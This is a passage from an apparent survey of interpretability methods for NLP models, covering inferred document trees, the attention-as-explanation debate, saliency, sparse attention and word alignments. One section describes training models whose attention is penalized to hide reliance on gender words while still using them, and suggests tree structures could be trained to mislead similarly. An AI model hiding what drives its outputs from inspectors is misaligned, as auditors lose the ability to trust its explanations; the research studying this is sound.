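Here P(w, root) is the probability that a word drawn at random from the documents is w and appears in a root sentence. Suppose root sentences contain 10 percent of all words, and "oppose" makes up 0.1 percent. By chance, 0.01 percent of all words would be "oppose" in a root sentence. If the actual figure is 0.05 percent, the ratio is 5 and its base-2 logarithm is 2.3. Words rarer in root sentences than expected by chance get a score of zero.

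On Yelp, the top ten words included "star", "rating", "deduct", "underwhelmed" and "sterne", which is German for "stars". On the debates, they included "oppose", "republican", "majority" and "thank". These words are strong clues to the label, and a classifier could use them without a tree. For writing quality, the list included "silicon", "valley", "venture" and "mp3", which suggests the model was learning which topics the better writers cover. This is why Ferracane and colleagues added the version with topic control.

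The test has two weaknesses. The measure favours rare words, and one of the top words on Yelp, "uuu", is a single prolific reviewer's way of writing a star rating. A sentence's position could also produce the same lists, because reviewers often give their verdict in the first or last sentence. A model that always chose the first sentence as the root, whatever its words, would seem to prefer rating words. A stricter test would compare root sentences only with other sentences at the same position. An inspector could also replace the typical words with neutral ones and see whether the root moves and whether the label changes.

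### Changes that made the trees deeper

Ferracane and colleagues then tried to get better trees on the topic-controlled writing quality task, the only one where the document tree had helped. They first removed the network that reads the sentence vectors in both directions before the tree is used, which let information bypass the tree.

They also repeated the step in which each sentence takes in information from its children, so that information from more distant descendants could reach it. The original pooling step takes the largest value at each position across all sentence vectors, which ignores the tree. They replaced it with a sum of the vectors, weighted by each sentence's probability of being the root.

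For comparison, they ran a conventional discourse parser on the same articles. It follows Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which describes a text as a hierarchy of units joined by relations such as elaboration. They converted the parser's output to dependency trees and merged the units within each sentence.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Height | Share of leaves | Arc length | Vacuous trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
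| Full model | 81.1 | 4.0 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 14% |
| Without the reading network | 77.8 | 11.5 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 4% |
| Same, with root-weighted sum | 75.6 | 7.4 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 3% |
| Same, with one extra step up the tree | 77.1 | 10.4 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 3% |
| Same, with four steps up the tree | 81.7 | 9.6 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 3% |
| Discourse parser | – | 25.1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0% |

Removing the reading network almost tripled the height of the trees, which suggests that the network had been doing work the tree was supposed to do. Four steps up the tree then restored accuracy to the full model's level, but these steps also added parameters, so the deeper trees may not have caused the recovery.

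Even the improved trees are less than half as high as the parser's, and their links are more than five times as long. Many sentences in the inferred trees still attach directly to the root, whereas most sentences in the parser's trees attach to a nearby sentence.

The parser makes mistakes too. *Worth Their Weights?* (Zeldes, 2026) reports a new record for parsing raw text into RST trees, but the score is only 55.1 on a measure that also requires correct labels. Ferracane and colleagues used a parser from 2014. Individual parsed links are therefore a poor standard. Averages such as mean tree height are probably more reliable, since a misplaced link can make a tree either deeper or shallower.

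### Auditing a ten-sentence document

The same statistics can be used to audit any model that infers document trees. Ferracane and colleagues give no formulas for height and arc length, but judging from their numbers, height appears to be the number of levels, counting the root as the first. Arc length is plausibly the number of positions between a sentence and its parent, averaged over all links and divided by the number of sentences.

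In a ten-sentence document, a star with sentence 1 as the root has distances to the root of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Their average is 5, so the arc length is 5 / 10 = 0.5. In a chain, each sentence's parent is the sentence before it, so every distance is 1 and the arc length is 0.1. The table adds three other shapes. The "three paragraphs" tree has sentences 2, 5 and 8 under sentence 1, each with the next two sentences below it.

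| Tree | Height | Share of leaves | Arc length | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star from sentence 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Star from sentence 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.28 | No |
| Star from sentence 1, but with sentence 3 under sentence 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.49 | No |
| Three paragraphs | 3 | 0.6 | 0.23 | No |
| Chain | 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No |

The share of vacuous trees leaves out two shapes that are nearly as empty. A star rooted at sentence 5 does not count as vacuous because its root is in the middle, and a star rooted at sentence 1 stops counting if a single link is moved. The share of leaves detects both shapes. Height does not distinguish the altered star from the three paragraphs, but the share of leaves and the arc length do.

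The chain gets the best value in every column, so an audit that checks only for stars would favor a model that, like RL-SPINN, had learned to produce chains. To prevent this, an inspector can count the links each tree shares with a chain over the same sentences. Tree height also grows with document length, so a fair comparison uses parsed trees of the same texts, as Ferracane and colleagues did.

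Trivial trees can match human annotations better than inferred trees do. In *Unsupervised Learning of Discourse Structures using a Tree Autoencoder*, Huber and Carenini (2021) adapted the method of Choi and colleagues to infer trees over the clauses of a document. They trained the model to reconstruct the document instead of predicting a label, because they suspected that labels had made earlier trees too specific to one task. After training on Yelp reviews, the model produced trees that matched 71.3 percent of the structure in human-annotated news articles. Trees built by making every sentence right-branching and joining the sentences in the same way matched 74.4 percent.

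Shuffling the text is another useful control. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) draws trees over the tokens in current language models by linking each token to the earlier token with the most similar internal representation. It then measures the share of connected four-token groups whose tokens are also next to each other in the text. For seven tokens, this share is 100% if the tree is a chain in text order and 5% if it is a star centered on the first token. The share was highest in the models' middle layers, and shuffling the input reduced it, so the groups depended on the original word order and not only on position.

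The same control would work for document trees. If a model still makes the first sentence the root of a star after the sentences are reordered, the tree reflects position. If the root moves with the sentence that contains "two stars", the tree more likely reflects the words.

### Can a vacuous tree be faithful?

One could argue that a vacuous tree may still describe the model accurately. Suppose a ten-sentence Yelp review opens with "Two stars, and only because of the price", and the model makes this sentence the root and attaches the other nine directly to it. If the model predicts two stars because of that sentence, the tree correctly shows what the prediction depends on, even though it doesn't resemble a discourse tree.

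This is a fair reply, but readers learn very little from such a tree. Of the billion possible trees over ten sentences, only four are vacuous, one for each permitted root. Once readers know that a tree is vacuous, they can learn only which of four sentences is the root, and they could learn the same thing from a highlight on that sentence.

A reader may wrongly take the links to mean that the other nine sentences elaborate on the first, when those sentences only have nowhere else to attach. The drawing also doesn't show which way information flows, so the same star can represent two different computations. In the original code, the root's content passes to every other sentence, while in the revised version the root collects content from the others.

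Being the root does not prove that a sentence decided the label, because in the full model other sentences can still affect the output through the pooling step. An inspector can test this by deleting each sentence in turn, restoring it before deleting the next. If the probability of a two-star rating falls from 0.80 to 0.30 without the root sentence and stays above 0.75 in every other case, highlighting the root is justified. If deleting sentence 6 has just as large an effect, the star-shaped tree leaves out part of the reason for the prediction.

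The best tree can be a star even when the edge probabilities put much of the weight on links between neighbouring sentences, so an inspector should check those probabilities before dismissing a model's structure as empty.

### Trees inferred for summaries

Summarization seems a better test for document trees than classification, because summarizing requires choosing the most important sentences. Liu, Titov and Lapata (2019), in *Single Document Summarization as Tree Induction*, built a model that selects sentences from news articles. Its trees can have several roots, one for each selected sentence. The training data mark which sentences to select, so the model learns the roots from direct supervision and has to infer only the links.

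This design gives the roots a clear meaning, since the model ranks sentences by their probability of being a root. The meaning of the links is less certain. The model computes its tree up to three times, using sentence vectors that reflect the previous tree, and repeating the computation made the trees deeper. Their average height rose from 3.6 to 6.2 on New York Times articles, compared with 10.6 for a discourse parser, and from 2.9 to 3.7 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 8.9 for the parser.

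Liu and colleagues also compared the inferred trees with chains. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 25.3 percent of the inferred links matched the parser's, against 21.4 percent for the better of two chains. On the New York Times articles, the figures were 21.6 and 21.3 percent, so the inferred trees were hardly closer to the parser's than a chain was. The inferred trees shared only about 30 percent of their links with the chains, so they were not chains themselves.

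On CNN and Daily Mail, the model's summaries scored 41.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a human-written summary, slightly above the 40.6 for a model with ordinary attention between sentences. People who read only the model's summaries could answer 65.3 percent of questions about the articles, more than with any competing system. These results are good evidence of the summaries' quality, but they do not test whether the model selected a sentence because of the sentences below it in the tree.

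*StructSum* (Balachandran, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2020) added Liu and Lapata's kind of document tree to a model that writes summaries in its own words. The model copied less, with copied passages averaging 9 words instead of 17, and drew on 24 percent of an article's sentences instead of 12 percent. These figures come from a version that also used links between sentences that mention the same person or thing.

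Its trees had an average depth of 2.9, and 88 percent of the sentences were leaves. Twenty-nine percent of the trees had a depth of 2, which makes them stars if depth counts levels.

Balachandran and colleagues show two articles whose summaries come from sentences near the root. In the first, about football clubs that wanted to sign the striker Tom Lawrence, every sentence used in the summary was the root or directly below it. In the second, four out of five were. But in trees this flat, most sentences are near the root anyway, and in a star all of them are. This would support the trees only if the unused sentences were clearly further from the root. The first tree offers some other evidence, because it groups the sentences about Lawrence separately from those about the clubs' interest.

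In *Abstractive Summarization Guided by Latent Hierarchical Document Structure*, Qiu and Cohen (2022) let the parser give some links and roots a weight of practically zero. Their model, HierGNN, uses each sentence's root probability as a sign of how general its content is. To control for model size, they replaced the tree computation with an ordinary attention block with about as many parameters. ROUGE-1 was 45.0 with the tree and 44.4 with the ordinary block on CNN and Daily Mail, and 45.4 and 45.1 on a BBC dataset. The tree computation therefore seems to help a little beyond the extra parameters, though this comparison doesn't test individual links.

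Qiu and Cohen do not report the height of the trees or the share of leaves, but they show one article, about a lunar eclipse, in detail. Its three most likely roots had probabilities of 9.8, 9.4 and 7.8 percent, while an even split across the article's twenty or more sentences would give each at most 5 percent. Because even the most likely root had under 10 percent, a drawing with a single root would hide most of the distribution. The model sensibly gave almost no weight to "Share your photos with CNN iReport". But of the three likely roots, only the one listing where the eclipse would be visible appears in the summary, and the other two explain what an eclipse is. They warn that their design assumes news-style writing, with the most important facts first.

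Summarization may still teach models something about discourse. *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers* (Xiao, Huber and Carenini, 2021) extracted trees from the ordinary attention weights of trained summarizers and compared them with human-annotated RST trees. The paper found discourse information in the weights, mostly in a single attention head, and the same head did best on news, repair instructions and a mixed collection of texts.

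Some recent work on long documents avoids the problem by computing the structure separately. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) uses a parser's discourse trees to check summaries for factual errors. *StrucSum* (2025) gives a large language model the text and a graph linking similar sentences. In one experiment on scientific papers, the model chose sentences from the graph alone. It scored 11.9 on ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, compared with 14.6 when it also had the text. A graph without words can therefore be quite informative about which sentences to choose, perhaps because it shows their order and how many neighbours each one has.

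In models that still infer the structure themselves, trivial shapes remain hard to outperform. In *From Global to Local*, graphs built from attention were no better for selecting summary sentences than graphs that follow sentence order or link each sentence to its neighbours.

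## Comparing inferred structures with attention weights

Most current language models already compute attention weights, so an inferred structure has to give a reader information that those weights don't. The weights are easy to display by shading each word according to its weight. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether such a display explains a prediction. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the two leading positions rest mainly on experiments, so it matters what those experiments measured.

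Most of them use a simple text classifier. An encoder, often an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, turns each word into a vector h_i. An attention layer gives each vector a weight α_i, and the label depends only on the sum Σ α_i · h_i.

### Different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

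Their other measures included the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in output after removing the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows averages, with a range where the classes differed.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and removal, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no mixing of words |
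|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Agreement is much higher in the last column, where the encoder processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the LSTM, which mixes information across words before the attention layer assigns its weights.

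Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights change the prediction by keeping the trained network fixed and shuffling the attention weights 100 times for each text. In one negative film review, "waste" had a high weight, but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave effectively the same output. They found very different weights for many other texts. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

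These results show that a prediction is often compatible with more than one attention heat-map, but not that the original heat-map is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several valid explanations, that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the altered weights.

### Erasing weights until the label changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard, testing only whether the weights rank the encoder's vectors correctly, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the label changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted ratings from reviews, with five or ten possible labels.

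Some of these models attended to whole sentences. In 8 to 12 percent of texts, erasing the highest weight changed the label while erasing a random one did not. The reverse happened in only 1 to 3 percent, so high weights carry some information. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither erasure changed the label, although these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a text often each contain enough evidence on their own.

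They then erased weights one after another, starting with the highest, until the label changed, and repeated this in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. A good ranking should change the label after few erasures. In all 16 models whose encoder mixed words or sentences, the gradient order took fewer erasures than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it took more.

When the encoder read the whole text in both directions and a single attention layer covered all the words, changing the label often required erasing a large share of the attention weights. It took fewer erasures when the encoder mixed only close neighbours, and far fewer when it did no mixing. In the models without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. These experiments therefore point to the same cause as Jain and Wallace's.

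### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces all the weights to a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that one explanation can be valid even if others exist.

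"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests, the first of which checks whether a task needs attention at all. Giving all words equal weights lowered the F1 score by only 0.004 and 0.008 on two news datasets, so the paper drops them. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also trained eight copies of the model with different random seeds. The attention weights were surprisingly similar across copies for film review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

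Another test gives the weights to a simpler model, which processes each word separately and must combine them using those weights. If the weights indicate which words matter, they should improve the simpler model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this test to compare the LSTM's weights with those of an adversary, a network trained on the whole dataset to imitate the LSTM's predictions while attending as differently as possible. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

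| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It usually performed much worse with the adversary's weights, even though adversaries with clearly different weights could match the original F1 scores almost exactly. On anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the LSTM's, but they had stayed closer to the originals.

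The LSTM's weights are therefore not arbitrary. But the test measures whether they help another model, not whether they are faithful to the LSTM. A human expert's highlights might also guide that model very well without reflecting how the LSTM works. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

### Weights trained to mislead

The adversary had to attend differently everywhere. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tried something closer to what a dishonest developer might do. They trained models to hide their use of particular words by adding a penalty to the training error:

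penalty = −λ · log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ when half the weight is on those words and 0.01λ when 1 percent is.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had skewed the data so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM model put 50.3 percent of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." and was 96.4 percent accurate. When training penalized attention to these words, their share fell to 0.08 percent and accuracy did not change. A model given biographies without the gender words was only 93.3 percent accurate, so the penalized model must still have used them.

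Three graduate students judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions. The manipulated highlights scored 2.67 out of 4, slightly below the 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the models used information that their attention weights did not reveal. On a task that depended entirely on pronouns, the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero after training. The LSTM model still got over 99 percent right, because its encoder had passed the information to neighbouring words. A model without an encoder, which had instead made the pronouns' vectors longer, fell to about 50 percent. The model multiplies each vector by its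 weight before adding them together, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

Hiding the information sometimes lowered accuracy. In another task, each film review came with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the penalty applied to the whole review. The LSTM model's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 percent, while BERT, a much larger model, stayed above 90 percent.

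The experiment shows that a low attention weight is poor evidence that a model didn't use a word, especially if the model's developer had a reason to make the word look unused. It doesn't show that ordinary training hides which words a model uses.

### Saliency methods as the alternative

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that much of this dispute is unnecessary. Researchers who display attention usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, which is what saliency methods are designed to show. These methods normally follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step of it. Jain and Wallace had used gradients to judge attention, which raises the question of why researchers wouldn't use the gradients directly.

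The simplest method takes the gradient for each word, which shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input vector. Multiplying the gradient by that vector estimates how much the word contributed. For example, if an output equals 3a + 0.5b, with a = 0.1 and b = 4, the output is more sensitive to a, but a contributes only 0.3 while b contributes 2. A gradient can be close to zero even for an important word, so a related method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Other methods pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, or remove each word in turn.

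Saving computation is a weak reason to prefer attention weights. A gradient takes one extra backward pass through the network, and removing each word in turn takes one run per word plus the original run.

Saliency methods have their own problems. Bastings and Filippova note that removing a word creates an unusual text, which may itself change the output, and that some methods have given unreliable results. They also concede that a list of word scores explains a prediction only in a narrow sense, because it leaves out how the words depend on each other. An inferred tree is supposed to show these dependencies.

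The case against using attention weights as explanations may also be weaker for tasks with two input texts. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study in which attention weights agreed with importance measures and human judgement on such tasks but did not faithfully explain predictions on tasks with a single text.

### Which criticisms apply to inferred structures

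In a soft structure, the edge probabilities are attention weights that must come from a mixture of trees. This requirement does not prevent information from bypassing the structure through the encoder.

The requirement also allows many alternative sets of weights. In a ten-sentence document, suppose each sentence can divide its weight among the nine other sentences and the option of having no parent. That gives nine free numbers per sentence, or 90 in total. Requiring exactly one root removes one of them, and ruling out cycles limits the values of the remaining 89 without fixing any. A classifier with two labels outputs only one probability, so many sets of edge probabilities may give the same output.

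A developer could also train a soft structure to mislead. A penalty could lower the probability of a link the developer wants to hide, while the network compensates by lengthening the vector at the other end of the link. Pruthi and colleagues' model compensated in this way when it had no encoder.

A hard structure avoids some of these problems. If the predictor combines words strictly in the order of a tree, there are no weights to shrink. Each word enters the computation at its place in the tree. Changing the tree changes the sequence of steps, even if the output stays the same.

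A hard tree doesn't show how much each part contributes. When the network merges "or" with "clever", it may discard almost all of "or" without changing the tree. An encoder can also move information between words before the first merge, and the shape of the tree can encode the label.

| What is displayed | What the predictor used | What can bypass it | What a change to it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
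| Ordinary attention weights | These weights, multiplied by the encoder's vectors | Mixing in the encoder; longer vectors can offset low weights | Whether the output depends on this weighting of the vectors |
| Edge probabilities of a soft structure | These probabilities, as weights in an average | The same, plus each unit's own vector | Whether the output depends on the average, if the new values still fit a mixture of trees |
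| Best tree of a soft structure | The edge probabilities, not this tree | The weight on all other trees, plus everything in the row above | How the model behaves with an input it normally never gets |
| Short list of trees, each run separately | Every tree on the list, in proportion to its weight | Mixing in the encoder; pooling | Whether a particular tree affected the weighted output |
| Hard tree | This tree | Mixing in the encoder; pooling; direct access to the text | Whether the order of combination matters |
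| Saliency scores for words | Nothing, since the scores come from a separate calculation | Little, if the method follows the whole computation | Nothing; the inspector has to change the words instead |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests also apply to inferred trees. Equal weights correspond to trivial trees, and their comparison of seeds to self-agreement. Their guide test would be a useful addition. An inspector could train a simple network without an encoder to combine words along the inferred trees, and compare it with networks that follow balanced trees or another parser's trees. Good results would show that the inferred trees contain information about the task, but not that the original predictor used it.

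### Are sparse weights easier to interpret?

Jain and Wallace hoped that hard, sparse or structured attention would be more transparent. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a workshop report, also lists sparse and structured latent computation among the proposals for making networks more interpretable. If attention gives most words a weight of exactly zero, the reader has fewer words to consider.

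Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, doubt that sparse attention makes a model easier to interpret, because the few remaining weights still belong to the encoder's vectors and not to words. They used gradients to measure how evenly the input words influence each vector, on a scale from 0 (a single word determines the vector) to 1 (all words influence it equally).

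| Model | Film reviews | News posts | Film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Sparse attention made little difference in most cases. Even if it selects only three vectors, each may depend on most of the text. Attention correlated better with the importance of the vectors than with that of the words, so sparse weights may still identify the vectors that matter.

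Meister and colleagues also report that, on film reviews, as attention became sparser, it agreed less with the importance of the words. They found a negative correlation between the sparsity setting and how widely importance was spread over the words, and conclude that sparser attention spreads importance more. But by their definition, a higher setting means sparser attention, so a negative correlation should mean that sparser attention spreads importance less. They also mention contrary evidence from Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made explanations more useful by a different measure.

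The same doubt applies to a short list of trees from SparseMAP. Zero weights reliably show which trees the predictor didn't use, but not which words influenced the vectors at the nodes of the remaining trees.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, take the more radical approach of making attention sparse in every layer of a trained language model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, information moves between positions only through attention, so making attention sparse directly restricts that movement.

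Their method adds a gate to each possible link between two tokens. Each gate is either open or closed, and the model learns the probability that it is open. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's prediction error. The pressure to close gates increases when the error is below this limit and eases when it is above.

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22 percent of its attention links, far fewer than one per token in each attention head. (A head is one of the separate sets of attention weights in each layer.) OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 percent. Prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

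Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. They replaced each component's activity with its activity on a misleading prompt and ranked the components by how much each replacement changed the output. They kept only the top components active and counted how many they needed to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

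The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads to copy a letter from earlier in the text, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In a separate analysis of the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", 5 heads carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model.

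This is better evidence for sparsity than a tidier heat-map would be, because it comes from interventions on the model. But a small circuit in the sparse model doesn't explain the original model, which may have reached the same answer through other links. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating the circuits as complete explanations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation. Fine-tuning comes too late for someone who must explain a decision the original model has already made.

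### Attention calibrated by removal

Early experiments mostly studied models with one set of attention weights, but a large language model can have more than a thousand. A common shortcut is to average the weights over all heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows that this average can be unreliable even when the individual heads contain useful information.

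Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient for how well its weights predict the effect of removing text:

score of a passage = Σ (coefficient of head × attention of head to the passage)

Suppose a model answers "21 yards" to a question about a football report. One attention head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "Texans" a weight of 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the two heads wrongly ranks "Texans" first, with 0.40 against 0.35 for "21". Weighting the heads by coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 instead gives "21" a score of 0.55 and "Texans" 0.16.

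To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, randomly hiding half of the tokens on average. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the model's original response changed. This takes about 64,000 runs but only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new response is then faster than running the model once.

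"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2's scores on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring passages or words and measuring how much less likely the response became. It also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and did about as well as a method that needs at least 32 removals for every new example. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, whose averaged attention performed quite poorly, and when AT2's coefficients came from a general dataset instead of the task at hand.

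*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image. It uses each region's attention values to predict the effect of blocking that region. The model has 32 layers with 36 heads each, so each region has 1,152 values.

These results answer part of the original criticism. Attention weights can reveal much about which text influenced an output, once researchers have checked them against the effects of removing text. The removals provide the evidence, and attention makes it possible to extend that evidence to new cases with little computation. AT2 adds up separate scores for each passage, so it can't show that one passage mattered only because of another.

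Averaging may also explain some of the negative findings. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a certain word. Averaged over heads and layers, attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages can't explain the failures, but individual heads might have differed.

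An inspector could calibrate edge probabilities in the same way, by removing edges from the structures inferred for many documents, recording the changes in output and checking whether edges with higher probabilities have larger effects. If they don't, a drawing that uses thicker lines for more probable edges is misleading. A parser usually produces far fewer sets of weights than a large language model has attention heads, so calibrating it should take fewer removals.

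### Comparing both on the same predictions

Few studies seem to directly compare an inferred structure with attention or saliency on the same predictions. Liu and Lapata present their trees as a way to understand what they call structured attention, but they compare the trees over words with those of a conventional parser. The inferred trees had an average height of 5.78, against 8.99 for the parser's. This comparison doesn't show whether a reader would have learned less from attention weights or saliency scores.

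A fair comparison would measure which display better predicts what the model does when the text changes. In "The film is not funny or clever", the word "clever" pushes the prediction towards negative if the model follows the wide tree, which negates both adjectives, and towards positive if it follows the narrow tree, which negates only "funny". Attention weights can't show this difference because they are never negative, but signed saliency scores can show it without a tree.

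The tree should have an advantage when two words change together. On the wide tree, deleting "not" reverses the effect of "clever", but on the narrow tree it doesn't. Separate scores for each word can't show this interaction. Bastings and Filippova mention an extension of integrated gradients that scores pairs of words, which would be a stronger competitor.

The researchers would need many sentences with pairs of edits like this one. For each sentence, they would use the tree, the attention weights and the pairwise saliency scores to predict the model's output after both edits, then run the model to see which prediction was closest. If the tree predicts the output no better than the pairwise scores do, the model may still have used the tree, but a reader could have learned as much from the scores, a method that works on any network.

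## Judging word alignments as explanations

An alignment links the units of two texts. A translation model can infer links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. An entailment model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, can infer links between the two sentences. These links are easier to judge than a tree, because anyone who knows German and English can see that "Hund" belongs with "dog". But even when a link pairs a word with its correct translation, it may have played no part in the model's choice of that translation.

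### How attention came to be read as alignment

Early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one vector, which worked badly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a model that keeps one vector per source word and uses attention to compute a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation. A small network computes the weights from the source vectors and the model's state just before it writes the word. This raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

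Bahdanau and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that the new word translates that source word, and they plot the weights for four sentences as grids. One grid correctly links the words of "zone économique européenne" to those of "European Economic Area" in reverse order. In another, the weight for "l'" in "l'homme" falls on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the next word. They conclude that the alignments agree well with intuition.

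The same paper contains two reasons for caution. First, the source vectors come from an encoder that has already mixed the words of the sentence. Second, Bahdanau and colleagues state that their alignment is not a latent variable, since the model computes an average and never picks a source word.

### Models that do pick a source word

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, trained translation models with an alignment variable that selects one source word for each word of the translation. The model makes a prediction for each possible source word and averages the predictions, weighted by each word's probability of being selected. Ordinary attention instead takes a weighted average of the source vectors and makes a single prediction from it, the same shortcut that soft trees take. The two methods agree if one source word has all the weight.

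The table shows their results for German to English. Entropy measures how widely the alignment spreads over the source words.

| Training method | BLEU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 32.8 | 1.24 |
| Exact sum over alignments | 33.3 | 0.82 |
| Variational attention | 33.7 | 0.54 |
| Hard attention | 31.4 | 0.05 |

If the entropies use natural logarithms, ordinary attention has the same entropy as an even split over about 3.5 words, and variational attention over about 1.7. Hard attention, which optimizes a cruder approximation of the exact sum, nearly always puts almost all its weight on one word, and its translations are the worst of the four.

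Variational attention produces two alignments. The translator computes the first before it writes each word. A second network, used only in training, computes the other from the complete translation. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the second alignment has better links for "actually" and "violent" because the network had access to the word that came next. The translator uses only the first alignment, even though the second would make a cleaner illustration.

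Even the first alignment accounts for only part of the predictor's input. Along with the selected source vector, the predictor receives a summary of the translation so far, which does not pass through the alignment.

Summing over every possible source word also takes time. Deng and colleagues doubted that their approach would scale to transformers, which already used the equivalent of 150 attention choices per translated word. Researchers who want alignments from transformers usually take them from ordinary attention weights.

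### Alignment error rate

The usual way to score an alignment is to compare it with links drawn by people. Human aligners mark some links as sure and others as merely possible, and every sure link also counts as possible. If A is the set of links the model proposes, S the set of sure links and P the set of possible links, the alignment error rate is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Take the German sentence "Er hat nicht gelacht." and the translation "He did not laugh". Suppose the aligners mark three links as sure: "He" with "Er", "not" with "nicht" and "laugh" with "gelacht". They also accept "did" with either "hat" or "gelacht", so there are five possible links, including the three sure ones.

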